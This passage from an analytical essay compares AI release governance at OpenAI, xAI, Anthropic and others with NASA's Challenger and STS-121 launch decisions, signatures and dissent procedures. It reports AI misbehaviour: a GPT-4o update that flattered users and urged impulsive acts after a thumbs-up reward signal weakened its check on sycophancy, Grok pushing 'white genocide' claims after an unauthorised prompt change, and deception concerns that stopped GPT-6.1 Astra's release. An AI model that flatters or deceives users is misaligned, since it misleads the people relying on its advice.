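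Astra is the best-documented case. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the August training pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns. Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

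OpenAI was clearly willing to stop, but it is much less clear whether its review bodies influenced the decision. OpenAI named neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the board's committee in its four announcements about Astra between 7 August and 3 September. In the system card, the finding that Astra was Critical begins with "we determined", which doesn't identify who decided. Perhaps the group recommended a delay and the chief executive agreed, which would be good evidence that the review works. Or he may have acted before the group met, in which case the delay depended more on his caution.

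NASA's decision to call off the launch on 27 January is easier to trace. The Presidential Commission could state which body made it, when (to the minute) and why, and what the team asked its members next. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because the Commission could question the people involved. But OpenAI has already promised to record the group's decisions. It could add a few lines to each system card giving the date the group met, what it recommended and whether the chief executive followed the advice.

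## AI launches decided informally or in haste

Outsiders have learned more about several of OpenAI's earlier release decisions from former directors and executives than from the company. Much of the evidence comes from the May 2026 trial of a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competing AI business, accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. The witnesses testified under oath, but Musk's lawyers presented many of them to support that accusation, and some had fallen out with Altman or started rival companies.

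| Release | Review due | What happened | Who decided | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Unclear | OpenAI launched it without telling its directors, according to one of them | Not disclosed | The launch itself; the director's account came in 2024 |
| GPT-4 in India, late 2022 | Approval by the joint safety board | Microsoft tested it on the public without approval | Microsoft; OpenAI's role is disputed | News reports from 2023 onwards |
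| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | Disputed | Altman allegedly called it exempt; an executive says she sent it for review anyway | Not disclosed | News reports, then testimony in 2026 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Tests under the *Preparedness Framework* | Staff reportedly had about a week for safety testing | OpenAI's leaders | Employees spoke to the press |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI's usual launch checks | OpenAI released it despite some testers' unease, then withdrew it | "We", in OpenAI's account | Users' screenshots, then OpenAI's post-mortem |

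### ChatGPT as a research preview

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview". Helen Toner, then a director of the nonprofit that controlled the company, said in a 2024 podcast that nobody had told the board in advance and that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*). She repeated this under oath at the trial. Lopatto (2026), who covered the testimony, reported that Toner had seen screenshots on Twitter and had not been surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little about what was going on.

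OpenAI had reasonable grounds to treat ChatGPT's launch as low-risk. The model came from its GPT-3.5 series, which outside developers could already use, so the product mostly made an existing ability easier to reach. But this reasoning covers only what the model could do, and ChatGPT's effect depended at least as much on how many people used it. NASA also let its lower levels approve some changes without telling headquarters, but it limited which ones. OpenAI has not published an equivalent rule for 2022.

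In the same interview, Toner made the more serious allegation that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, leaving the directors unable to tell how well those processes worked. The board fired him in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and he returned within days. At the Musk trial he testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to MEXC's *Altman denies deception as Musk trial puts OpenAI’s future on the line* (2026).

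OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, responded to the podcast without addressing Toner's specific claims. He cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had concluded that the old board did not fire Altman over product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. That finding concerns the directors' motives and does not contradict Toner's account of the launch. Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, pointed out that employees, the press and the public had not been able to see WilmerHale's report.

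Toner's claim about the launch is fairly strong evidence of what she knew, but it doesn't establish who approved ChatGPT or what safety checks the model had passed.

### GPT-4 in India

OpenAI and Microsoft had a clearer rule for GPT-4, because their joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to approve such models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without that approval. They did not know which model they were talking to, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an investigation by The New Yorker.

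Microsoft announced its Bing chatbot in February 2023. It soon behaved erratically in long conversations, and Microsoft limited them to five turns. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* then revealed that the company had been testing the chatbot in India since November and that users there had already complained of similar problems. The test had produced a useful warning about three months before the wider launch, though it is unclear who at either company saw it.

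The body that was supposed to decide on the test did not do so, and later reports differ on OpenAI's part in this. In *OpenAI #12*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes Keach Hagey's Wall Street Journal investigation of Altman's firing. According to his summary, Altman "allowed" Microsoft to run the test and did not tell OpenAI's directors about the breach. According to Madhyamam Online, The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI objected but neither stopped the test nor reported it to its board.

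TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the Indian test as one of the red flags that led the directors to fire Altman. The directors could not enforce the rule because they did not know that anyone had broken it. Aldrich was in a similar position in 1985, when Marshall did not report its launch constraints to him as required.

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had cleared three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had cleared only one. Mowshowitz tells the same story, but he also relies on Hagey, so his account is not independent confirmation. If the joint board had sent its decisions straight to the directors, they would not have had to depend on what Altman told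 them.

### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed approval

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, described a similar dispute in a video deposition shown to the jury. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the joint safety board. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. She sent the model to the joint board anyway as a precaution.

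Peters does not name the model, but Mowshowitz, summarizing Hagey's reporting, identifies it as GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Mowshowitz thought that skipping the review would not have been crazy in this case, but he objected to the alleged false statement about the lawyers.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo went further than Murati, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site. That claim is hard to reconcile with Murati's testimony that she made sure the model went through the board. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk's lawyers hired, assumed that Molo's version was correct and testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion is therefore not evidence for Molo's version.

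In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote a memo to the independent directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and included the Turbo episode. The memo does not independently corroborate Murati's account. Sutskever told lawyers in October 2025 that he had heard the story from her and had never asked Kwon about it. He also did not know whether the model had gone through the joint board, and he said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

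The allegation that Altman lied about the legal advice therefore rests mainly on Murati's testimony. She was in a good position to know what each man told her, and she acted on the discrepancy at the time. Altman may still have misunderstood something Kwon had said. At NASA, Weeks and Aldrich also remembered conversations about the 1983 waiver differently, but the Presidential Commission could look up its date and who had signed it. A one-line written ruling from OpenAI's lawyers would have settled most of this dispute.

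The joint board's approval might not have shown much about whether a model was safe. In her testimony, Toner compared building AI models to alchemy, and Lopatto took her to mean that nobody had a clear-cut way to test for safety. But even a weak review would have shown which executives knew about a release and agreed to it.

### GPT-4o's week of testing

OpenAI published the first version of its release process, the *Preparedness Framework*, in December 2023. GPT-4o, released on 13 May 2024, was one of the first big launches under it. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported complaints from employees that the company's leaders had fixed the launch date in advance and that the safety tests had been squeezed into about a week. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

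A week can be enough time for testing, since staff can run many automated tests in a few days, but it leaves little time to investigate a surprising result. It is a bigger problem if leaders set the launch date before they have the results, because nobody then has to justify the launch, and testers have to justify any delay.

The complaints continued the following year, when Storyboard18, an Indian news site, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had recently given its safety testers only a few days for new models, less than in the past. OpenAI was then preparing to release a model called o3. The Financial Times cited eight people familiar with the matter. The accounts of GPT-4o and o3 are consistent, but both rely heavily on anonymous sources, and neither identifies a danger that the testers missed for lack of time.

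### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one of its own release decisions in unusual detail. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it updated the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, many of whom had begun to ask it for very personal advice.

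*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reported that users soon shared screenshots of the model's flattery. OpenAI monitored the update for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could reverse the update because it had kept the weights on its own machines.

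OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was brief, and Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called it "relatively thin". He was much more impressed by the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), published on 2 May, and compared it to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

According to the post-mortem, this problem began when OpenAI combined several changes. OpenAI uses several "reward signals" to score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

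Boeing's hazard analysis for the shuttle had a similar gap, because it considered one subsystem at a time. Unlike Boeing, OpenAI did examine the combined product before release, in four ways:

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result for the update | Could it block a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good | Not specified |
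| Spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model seemed to experienced staff | Some thought it felt slightly off | Not in this case |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No problem reported | Yes, but tests of hallucination and deception mostly only tracked progress |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it | Not specified |

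None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. The expert testers did not name sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style.

The A/B test was also less independent than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up ratings and then used such ratings to help judge it. A model that had learned to please people would be expected to do well on that test whether or not its answers were good for them. The test resembled the second seal in the shuttle's booster joints, a backup that was likely to fail for the same reason as the first seal.

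The update's measured results were good, but some testers had a bad feeling about it, and OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold it back. The company wrote that it launched the update because of positive signals from users who had tried the model, and that this "was the wrong call."

Before launching, OpenAI could have asked the testers to work out what was bothering them and written a quick test for it. The update was to a product that already worked, so waiting another week would have done little harm. Still, the decision is easy to criticise in hindsight. Experienced testers probably feel uneasy about many updates that turn out fine, and a company that stopped for every vague doubt would release very little.

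OpenAI announced several changes to its process:

- It would explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch and treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block it. It committed to doing so even on qualitative evidence, and even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to its launch checks, improve its other evaluations and A/B tests, and give more weight to spot checks.
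- For some updates, it would first let volunteers try an "alpha" version and give feedback.
- It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced the April one in advance because it expected the change to be minor.

The promise to block launches on qualitative evidence is the most important, because it directly addresses the choice OpenAI got wrong. But the company did not say who would give the explicit approval or whether testers' doubts would be recorded in writing. The post-mortem also uses "we" for the decision to launch, and it omits the number of testers who raised doubts and the rank of the people who weighed them. It explains why OpenAI released the model, but outsiders can't tell from it who was responsible.

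Sycophancy was not one of the *Preparedness Framework*'s Tracked Categories, so the update also fell largely outside the framework, and the Safety Advisory Group had no particular reason to examine it. NASA's list of critical items covered every part whose failure could destroy the vehicle. By contrast, OpenAI had a formal process for only a few extreme dangers and admitted that its process for general behaviour was "less robust and formalized".

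OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that the change was real, because deception is one of the problems it had promised would block a launch. But OpenAI's managers had poor test results to justify that decision. In April 2025, only the testers' impressions were bad, although the measurements were good. It is unclear whether impressions alone would stop a launch today.

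### Grok

xAI, Musk's AI company, had a failure in May 2025 that involved even less deliberation. Its chatbot Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions in the early hours of 14 May, circumventing the company's review process for such changes. It promised additional checks so that employees could not change the instructions without review. The public found out from Grok's own posts. xAI had a review process, but evidently one person could get round it, and the change reached users immediately because it needed no new training.

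Three months later, in August 2025, Microsoft held back an xAI model. Microsoft sells access to many developers' models through its Azure cloud service, and it had moved quickly to add new ones earlier that year. *Microsoft Slows Rollout of Elon Musk's Grok 4 AI Model* (Harikrishnan A, 2025) reported that it offered Grok 4 only as a restricted preview because of safety concerns. In India, Microsoft had reportedly been the less cautious of two partners. With Grok 4, it was a distributor that could refuse to put a supplier's model on full sale, much as NASA could refuse a contractor's hardware.

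Microsoft had much less power over the release of Grok 4 than NASA had over shuttle flights, which could not happen without it. xAI was already offering the model through its own services, and a developer can usually release a model without any particular distributor. The restriction could still protect Azure's customers, and it gave xAI a commercial reason to deal with the concerns.

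## Signatures and personal accountability

Unlike OpenAI's post-mortem on GPT-4o, NASA's readiness certificates named individuals, so investigators could ask each signer what he had known. A signer attested that his part of the shuttle was fit to fly, usually relying on other people's work. McDonald, Thiokol's motor project manager, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he had to sign for every defect in Criticality 1 hardware before it could fly.

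The formal signing ended with the readiness review. McDonald said that people settled any later problems orally. At the last scheduled meeting before launch, Moore asked each contractor whether it was ready, and Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy Space Center answered for the company. McDonald and his boss, Kilminster, alternated in that role, and McDonald held it for Challenger.

### The teleconference of 27 January

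Ebeling phoned McDonald at about 4 p.m. to say that Thiokol's engineers were worried about the cold. The forecast for launch time was 26°F. McDonald asked the engineers to recommend a minimum launch temperature, and wanted this to be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

The first conference call, at 5:45 p.m., had a poor connection. Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's shuttle projects and was Mulloy's boss, thought Thiokol was raising questions that needed study. His deputy, Judson Lovingood, thought the company wanted a delay and phoned Reinartz afterwards to suggest alerting Aldrich at Level II.

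The main call began at 8:45 p.m. and linked Thiokol's plant in Utah with Marshall and Kennedy. The engineers argued that cold would make the O-rings seal more slowly. The worst leak of soot past a primary ring had occurred on the coldest flight, 51-C, when the rings were at 53°F. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, therefore recommended waiting to launch until the rings were at least 53°F.

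The evidence was incomplete. Soot had also passed the rings on 61-A, at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the soot from the cold flight was blacker and had spread further, but when asked to quantify his concern, he said he could not.

Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, which might force NASA to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection.

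Kilminster then asked for a five-minute private caucus, which lasted about half an hour. Thompson sketched the joint for the managers and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot, but both gave up when they felt nobody was listening. According to Boisjoly's account in the Online Ethics Center's *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch*, the general manager, Jerry Mason, asked whether he was the only one who wanted to fly. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth executive, Calvin Wiggins, decided to recommend launching, without polling the engineers.

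The executives reasoned that the primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the secondary ring would seal if the primary did not. The second argument relied on a backup that NASA had officially stopped counting on in 1982. Mason acknowledged that this technically broke NASA's rules, according to UPI (1986). Lovingood defended the reasoning, saying the secondary ring still worked as a backup in the first fraction of a second after ignition, before the joint bent.

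Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that its motors were ready. That evening, he said, he felt he had to prove that they would fail, and he could not. Lovingood said he had heard nobody at NASA demand such proof. The Presidential Commission sided with the engineers and concluded that Thiokol had reversed its position at Marshall's urging to accommodate a major customer.

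Kilminster read out the new recommendation at about 11 p.m. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed. Nobody spoke, including McDonald, who was sitting across the table from him. McDonald later said he had thought the engineers in Utah might have re-evaluated their data.

### Kilminster's fax and McDonald's refusal

Hardy asked Thiokol to put the recommendation in writing and sign it. McDonald assumed he would have to sign because he was the company's senior representative at Kennedy. He testified that he told Mulloy he would not sign and that someone at the plant would have to. Kilminster signed it instead and sent it as a one-page fax.

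In notes he gave the Presidential Commission, McDonald recalled being surprised that the fax did not mention a specific temperature. Anyone could have checked the engineers' original limit against a forecast, but the version Kilminster signed recommended launching on 28 January however cold it was.

No unsigned form records McDonald's refusal. Mulloy testified that he knew of no one asking McDonald to sign, which would have been unusual because Kilminster signed all of Thiokol's readiness documents. Reinartz said a written statement was normal practice at that stage, while McDonald said it was not. McDonald also rejected press reports that his boss had overruled him, saying, "I chose not to sign that." Kilminster's name on the fax is consistent with both McDonald's account and Mulloy's.

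McDonald's next actions are better documented. While waiting for the fax, he told the NASA managers that he would cancel the launch because of the cold seals, ice on the pad and a storm that was keeping the booster recovery ships away. Reinartz confirmed that McDonald gave these three reasons. McDonald also recalled saying that he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry.

### Reinartz's decision

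At about 11:30 p.m. Reinartz and Mulloy phoned Aldrich. They told him that NASA might lose about $1 million worth of parachutes and other booster parts because of the storm, but they did not mention the argument over the O-rings. When Robert Hotz, a member of the Presidential Commission, later asked Reinartz whether he was the one who had decided not to take the matter to Level II, Reinartz answered, "That is correct, sir."

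Mulloy said he saw nothing left to escalate because Thiokol and Marshall's engineers had ended the call in agreement. He added that the launch rules set no temperature limit for the joints. They did cover weather in the recovery area, which is why Aldrich heard about the parachutes. There was also a 31°F limit for the surrounding air, but Mulloy told the Presidential Commission that he would have expected Aldrich's side to judge the general weather. Aldrich testified that the programme's requirements clearly called for critical problems to be reported to him and then to Level I.

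*The Challenger Accident*, a history sympathetic to Marshall, argues that the center's managers had studied the joints and believed they were not hazardous. That belief may well explain why Reinartz was satisfied. But the contractor had just reversed a recommendation against launching, which Reinartz could not remember happening before, and that was a good reason to tell Aldrich even if Reinartz thought the final answer was right.

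At about 5 a.m. Reinartz and Mulloy told William Lucas, Marshall's director, about the dispute and showed him the fax. Lucas testified that he did not pass the concern on because the document Kilminster had signed indicated that the temperature would not matter much. Lucas and Hardy said they would have objected to the launch if they had known how many of Thiokol's engineers still opposed it.

The evidence for each step varies:

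| Step | Written at the time | Known from testimony or later notes |
|---|---|---|
| Thiokol advises against launching below 53°F | Charts sent by fax | Marshall's reaction |
| Private caucus | Kilminster's handwritten reasons for launching | The engineers' objections, Mason's remark to Lund, the executives' decision |
| Thiokol reverses its advice | Signed fax; a note McDonald later found in his suit pocket | Reinartz's question and the silence after it |
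| McDonald refuses to sign | None apparent | McDonald's account; Mulloy's denial that he knew of a request |
| Reinartz does not tell Level II | None apparent | His own admission |

McDonald signed his longer notes on 13 February, three days after he first told the Presidential Commission about the argument. Personal notes still helped investigators. Reinartz told Ride that nobody had recommended reporting the matter to Aldrich, but when Keel cited notes by Lovingood, Reinartz's deputy, Reinartz acknowledged that Lovingood had earlier advised doing so. He may have thought Ride was asking about what happened after the main call.

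### What happened to the people involved

Kilminster was the only one of the four executives to keep his responsibilities when Thiokol reorganised, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Morton Thiokol Demotes Some Who Approved Shuttle Launch*. Wiggins became a deputy, and Mason and Lund lost authority over the booster engineers. At Marshall, Reinartz asked to return to his previous job, citing health and personal reasons. Lucas and Hardy retired. NASA reassigned Mulloy to Washington, and he then retired early on a reduced pension, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Rocket Manager Named in Wrongful Death Suit to Retire*.

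Boisjoly complained in *Accountability* that all of them had moved or retired "without any penalty". That is a slight overstatement, since some executives lost authority, but the consequences had little to do with who had signed.

McDonald said that Thiokol had "set aside" both him and his responsibilities after he testified, and Rogers said McDonald appeared to be "punished for being right". Thiokol denied punishing him or Boisjoly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Thiokol Aide Denies Pair Were Punished*. Representative Edward Markey then introduced a resolution that threatened to bar the company from future NASA contracts. Thiokol relented, promoted McDonald to vice-president and put him in charge of redesigning the joints, according to Michigan Public (2021). Boisjoly sued the company, claiming its negligence had destroyed his health and career, but a judge dismissed his suits, according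 to Deseret News' *Federal judge dismisses Boisjoly's lawsuits against Thiokol*. McDonald's position recovered because Congress and the Commission put pressure on Thiokol, which a less famous dissenter could not have expected.

The government and Thiokol, not the individual managers, paid $7.7 million to four of the astronauts' families, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Challenger Settlements Disclosed*. Jane Smith, the widow of Challenger's pilot, tried to hold Mulloy personally liable. The Congressional Research Service's *Liability Issues Associated with the Space Shuttle Columbia Disaster* explains that the courts shielded him and the government because her husband's work on Challenger was part of his military service. That reasoning applied whether or not Mulloy had acted carelessly.

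Kilminster's signature on Thiokol's launch recommendation gave NASA less legal protection than it might seem. GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1988) explains that NASA preferred a settlement to a lawsuit because Thiokol might have argued that NASA had waived its temperature specifications by accepting the joint's design, or that NASA had used economic pressure to obtain the recommendation. The two were negotiating another production contract at the time. In the settlement, Thiokol accepted a $10 million cut in its fee on condition that NASA did not formally conclude that the company was responsible.

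### Who signs for an AI release

Among AI developers, Anthropic comes fairly close to assigning responsibility to one person. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, interprets the safety policy, proposes changes to it, and oversees how the company carries it out, including whether the work has enough resources. The same officer reviews major contracts and receives reports that Anthropic has broken the policy. Complaints about the officer also go to at least one board member, which is a sensible precaution when one person has so many duties.

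Anthropic requires the officer's "approval" but does not specify a signature. The officer and the chief executive make the final decision together, so an outsider who knows that both approved a release can't tell whether one had doubts and deferred to the other.

OpenAI's chief executive can delegate release decisions, so outsiders need to know whether he delegated a particular one, and to whom. Google DeepMind's and Meta's February 2025 frameworks assigned approval to groups, not to a single official. None of these companies promises to publish a signed release approval, and none appears to have published one for a major model.

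Legal responsibility also falls mainly on the companies. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act place their duties on the developer, not on the officer who approves a release. An executive could still be sued personally for something like fraud, but one who honestly approves a model that turns out to be dangerous is probably more likely to lose their job or reputation than to be held personally liable.

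### Whether a signature improves the decision

The usual argument for requiring a named signature is that people think harder when they may have to defend a decision later. McDonald, for example, was already imagining a board of inquiry. A signature also gives investigators somebody to question, even if it doesn't change the decision.

Kilminster's case supports the other side. He had already signed the readiness papers that left out the O-rings, and he signed the fax the same evening he had declined to recommend a launch. Signing was a routine part of his job, and it evidently did not make him hold to his engineers' advice.

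A signature can also help other people avoid responsibility. Hardy's refusal to launch without Thiokol's agreement was a reasonable safeguard, but once Marshall had that agreement in writing, Lucas could treat the question as closed. McDonald's refusal to sign kept his name off the recommendation but did not stop the launch, because his boss could sign instead. One evening at NASA can't show how signatures affect decisions in general, but it suggests that a refusal has little force when somebody else can sign.

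The wording above the signature probably matters more. If Kilminster had been required to write down the lowest temperature at which Thiokol would launch, he would have had to defend a number or admit he didn't have one. An AI developer could similarly require its approver to state which model version the approval covers, who may use it, which safeguards must be working and what test result would cancel the approval. Signers can also alter a statement they don't accept, as NASA officials did in 2006 when they crossed out words on a shuttle certificate.

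## Recording dissent before a launch or release

The shuttle certificate with the crossed-out words was for STS-121, a flight of the shuttle Discovery in July 2006. NASA's chief engineer and its safety chief voted against launching and wrote their reasons on the form, but the administrator approved the launch. Thiokol's engineers had also lost their argument in 1986, but the officials at the top of the shuttle programme never heard it. By 2006 NASA had lost a second shuttle and had begun to change who could object to a launch and who had to hear those objections.

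### Why the Columbia board wanted a separate authority

After the Challenger accident, NASA set up a safety office at headquarters, as the Presidential Commission had recommended. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the head of that office had no direct authority over safety work across the agency, and that safety staff still depended on programmes and centres for money. By 2003 the shuttle programme controlled both its own engineering and its own safety work, and decided for itself how much oversight it needed.

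The board wanted to take technical requirements, and the power to waive them, away from the programme. A programme manager has to worry about cost and schedule, so one who can also waive requirements will be tempted to relax them when the programme is running late. The board's main model was the US Navy's submarine programmes, in which a separate technical organisation owned the requirements and programme managers could not change them without its approval.

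The Navy had logged more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. That impressive record doesn't show how much separate ownership contributed, because the Navy also trained its people intensively and its reactors were probably a more settled technology than the shuttle.

Columbia's last flight provides more direct evidence. Engineers studying the foam strike asked for pictures of the wing, and managers refused. The engineers then had to show that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it, much as Lund had felt he had to prove that Thiokol's motors would fail. Engineers at two NASA centres also discussed their worries in emails that never reached the managers running the mission. NASA had an anonymous safety reporting system, but the board learned from interviews that minority opinions still had trouble moving up the agency.

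The board therefore recommended an independent authority "responsible for technical requirements and all waivers to them", funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023), a seminar at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, described how NASA first proposed a system of "warrant holders" independent of the programmes, then moved to a looser balance between project managers, engineers and safety staff. Under this arrangement, the engineers and safety staff have their own funding and reporting lines.

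NASA calls the officials who hold this power technical authorities. NASA's *NID 7120.148*, an interim directive that took effect in December 2024 and was set to expire a year later, requires a programme to get their formal agreement before accepting any remaining risk to safety or mission success. If the risk is to human safety, the people who would bear it, such as astronauts, must also consent.

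The separation is incomplete. The programme manager has a say in who becomes the programme's engineering authority, and managers at each NASA centre sign the appraisals of the technical authorities who work there. Each centre's director is also responsible for carrying out the programmes NASA assigns to it. An engineer who holds up a launch may therefore annoy the people who judge his work.

### How a formal dissent works

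NASA had a written procedure for dissent by 2007, and renamed it "formal dissent" in 2020. It reserves the procedure for serious disagreements. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, a set of slides on the 2007 version, excluded complaints such as "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it." According to Hyde and colleagues, anyone can raise a formal dissent regardless of seniority, but they need a well-supported argument against a decision already made.

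Under the 2024 directive, a dissent moves as follows:

1. A team member who disagrees with a decision chooses whether to support it fully anyway or to raise a formal dissent.
2. The dissenter documents the objection in coordination with the other side and communicates it to at least two levels of management above the original decision.
3. If there is time, the two sides write a joint paper with the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, the likely effects and their recommendations. Both must approve it. In an emergency they can present the case orally and write it up afterwards.
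4. The next level of management decides. If a programme manager and a technical authority are at odds, their superiors try to settle the dispute together, one level at a time.
5. Management gives the dissenter its decision in writing and keeps a copy in the programme's records. The dissenter can appeal, if necessary as far as the NASA administrator.

The joint paper is probably the most useful part of the dissent process, because the manager has to agree that it states the objection fairly before it goes to higher management. That makes it much harder for a concern to be left out of a summary, as the concern about the O-rings was. A rule like this would also have required Reinartz to tell Aldrich about the argument with Thiokol, but only if someone had raised a dissent, and nobody spoke when Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed.

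A dissent doesn't automatically stop the work. NASA wants the two sides to settle the matter first "whenever possible", but a manager who disagrees with a technical authority can proceed "at risk" in the meantime after informing the next level up. This is sensible for a design choice that engineers can later reverse, but an appeal that succeeds after a launch comes too late to stop it and is mostly useful to investigators.

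Hyde and colleagues also warned about "churn", their word for disputes that drag on. Most often, a programme has accepted a risk and people still strongly disagree, but nobody has filed a dissent. Some may be afraid to file, and others may think the issue isn't worth the trouble. In the seminar, churn also included cases where a dissenter has been through the whole process and still objects. An organisation needs a way to end arguments, but this label could discourage someone from coming back with new evidence.

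### The no-go votes on STS-121

Discovery's review in June 2006 came before the 2007 procedure. The dispute was about ice-frost ramps, pieces of foam that kept ice from forming on 37 metal brackets on the external tank. NASA had already removed a larger set of foam ramps from the tank after a one-pound chunk broke off during the previous flight. Engineers had wanted to redesign the ice-frost ramps too, but the new version did worse than the old one in wind tunnel tests.

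The foam that destroyed Columbia weighed 1.67 pounds. The largest piece NASA had documented from an ice-frost ramp weighed 0.121 pounds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*, but computer models suggested that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away and that one could cause a catastrophe if it came off at the worst time and place. NASA therefore rated the ramps "probable/catastrophic", which put them in the unacceptable-risk category. Harwood (2006) reported in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* that no shuttle had ever flown with a system in that category.

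The senior officials disagreed about the rating and about what followed from it:

| Official | View of the risk | Position on the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Wayne Hale, shuttle programme manager | Agreed with the rating | Fly a few times while engineers redesign the ramps |
| Chris Scolese, chief engineer | Could lose the shuttle | No-go, but would not appeal |
| Bryan O'Connor, safety chief | "Just barely" unacceptable for the shuttle, acceptable for the crew | No-go, but would not appeal |
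| Bill Gerstenmaier, head of space flight | Extremely unlikely to stop the shuttle returning | Fly |
| Michael Griffin, administrator | Disagreed that a disaster was "probable" | Fly |

Griffin pointed out that the shuttle had flown 113 times with these ramps and that they had never caused a loss, according to Spaceflight Now's *Shuttle launch date set despite safety objections* (2006). He doubted that a loss was probable over the next 16 flights. But the rating referred to the whole life of the programme, or roughly 100 flights. Suppose that the ramps had an even chance of destroying a shuttle over 100 flights, with the same risk on each flight. The chance of flying 113 times without a loss would be 46 per cent, so this record was weak evidence against the rating. On the same assumption, the chance of a loss in the next 16 flights would be only about one in ten. Griffin and the engineers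 who chose the rating could therefore both have been roughly right, because they were considering different numbers of flights.

Griffin also noticed that the models predicted more damage than NASA had seen, and called this a "red flag" that the agency didn't understand the foam well enough. He concluded that NASA needed to fly to learn more. That was risky, but his argument was better than Marshall's in 1985 because he had a plan for the crew if he was wrong. Falling foam would not stop Discovery from reaching orbit, where cameras and inspections should reveal any serious damage. The astronauts could try to repair it, or shelter on the International Space Station until another shuttle or a Russian Soyuz capsule picked them up.

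O'Connor and Scolese accepted this reasoning about the crew but still refused to sign the form as printed. Both men crossed out the statement "I concur with proceeding with this mission". Scolese wrote, "I remain no go based upon potential loss of vehicle" (quoted in Harwood, 2006, *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*). He added that he would not appeal, because the crew could use the station. O'Connor also declared himself no-go, but wrote that he did "concur with proceeding with mission". He later explained that the risk was too high for the shuttle programme to accept, but that the administrator had the authority to accept it.

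Hale said he agreed with the rating for a similar reason, that a programme manager should not take on such a risk by himself. The rating and the votes therefore sent the decision up to someone with authority over the whole agency, which Marshall had failed to do with its launch constraints. Griffin then had to defend his decision in public. He said waiting would only create more schedule pressure later, because NASA had to finish the space station before the shuttle's retirement in 2010. He also said he would move to shut the programme down if NASA lost another shuttle.

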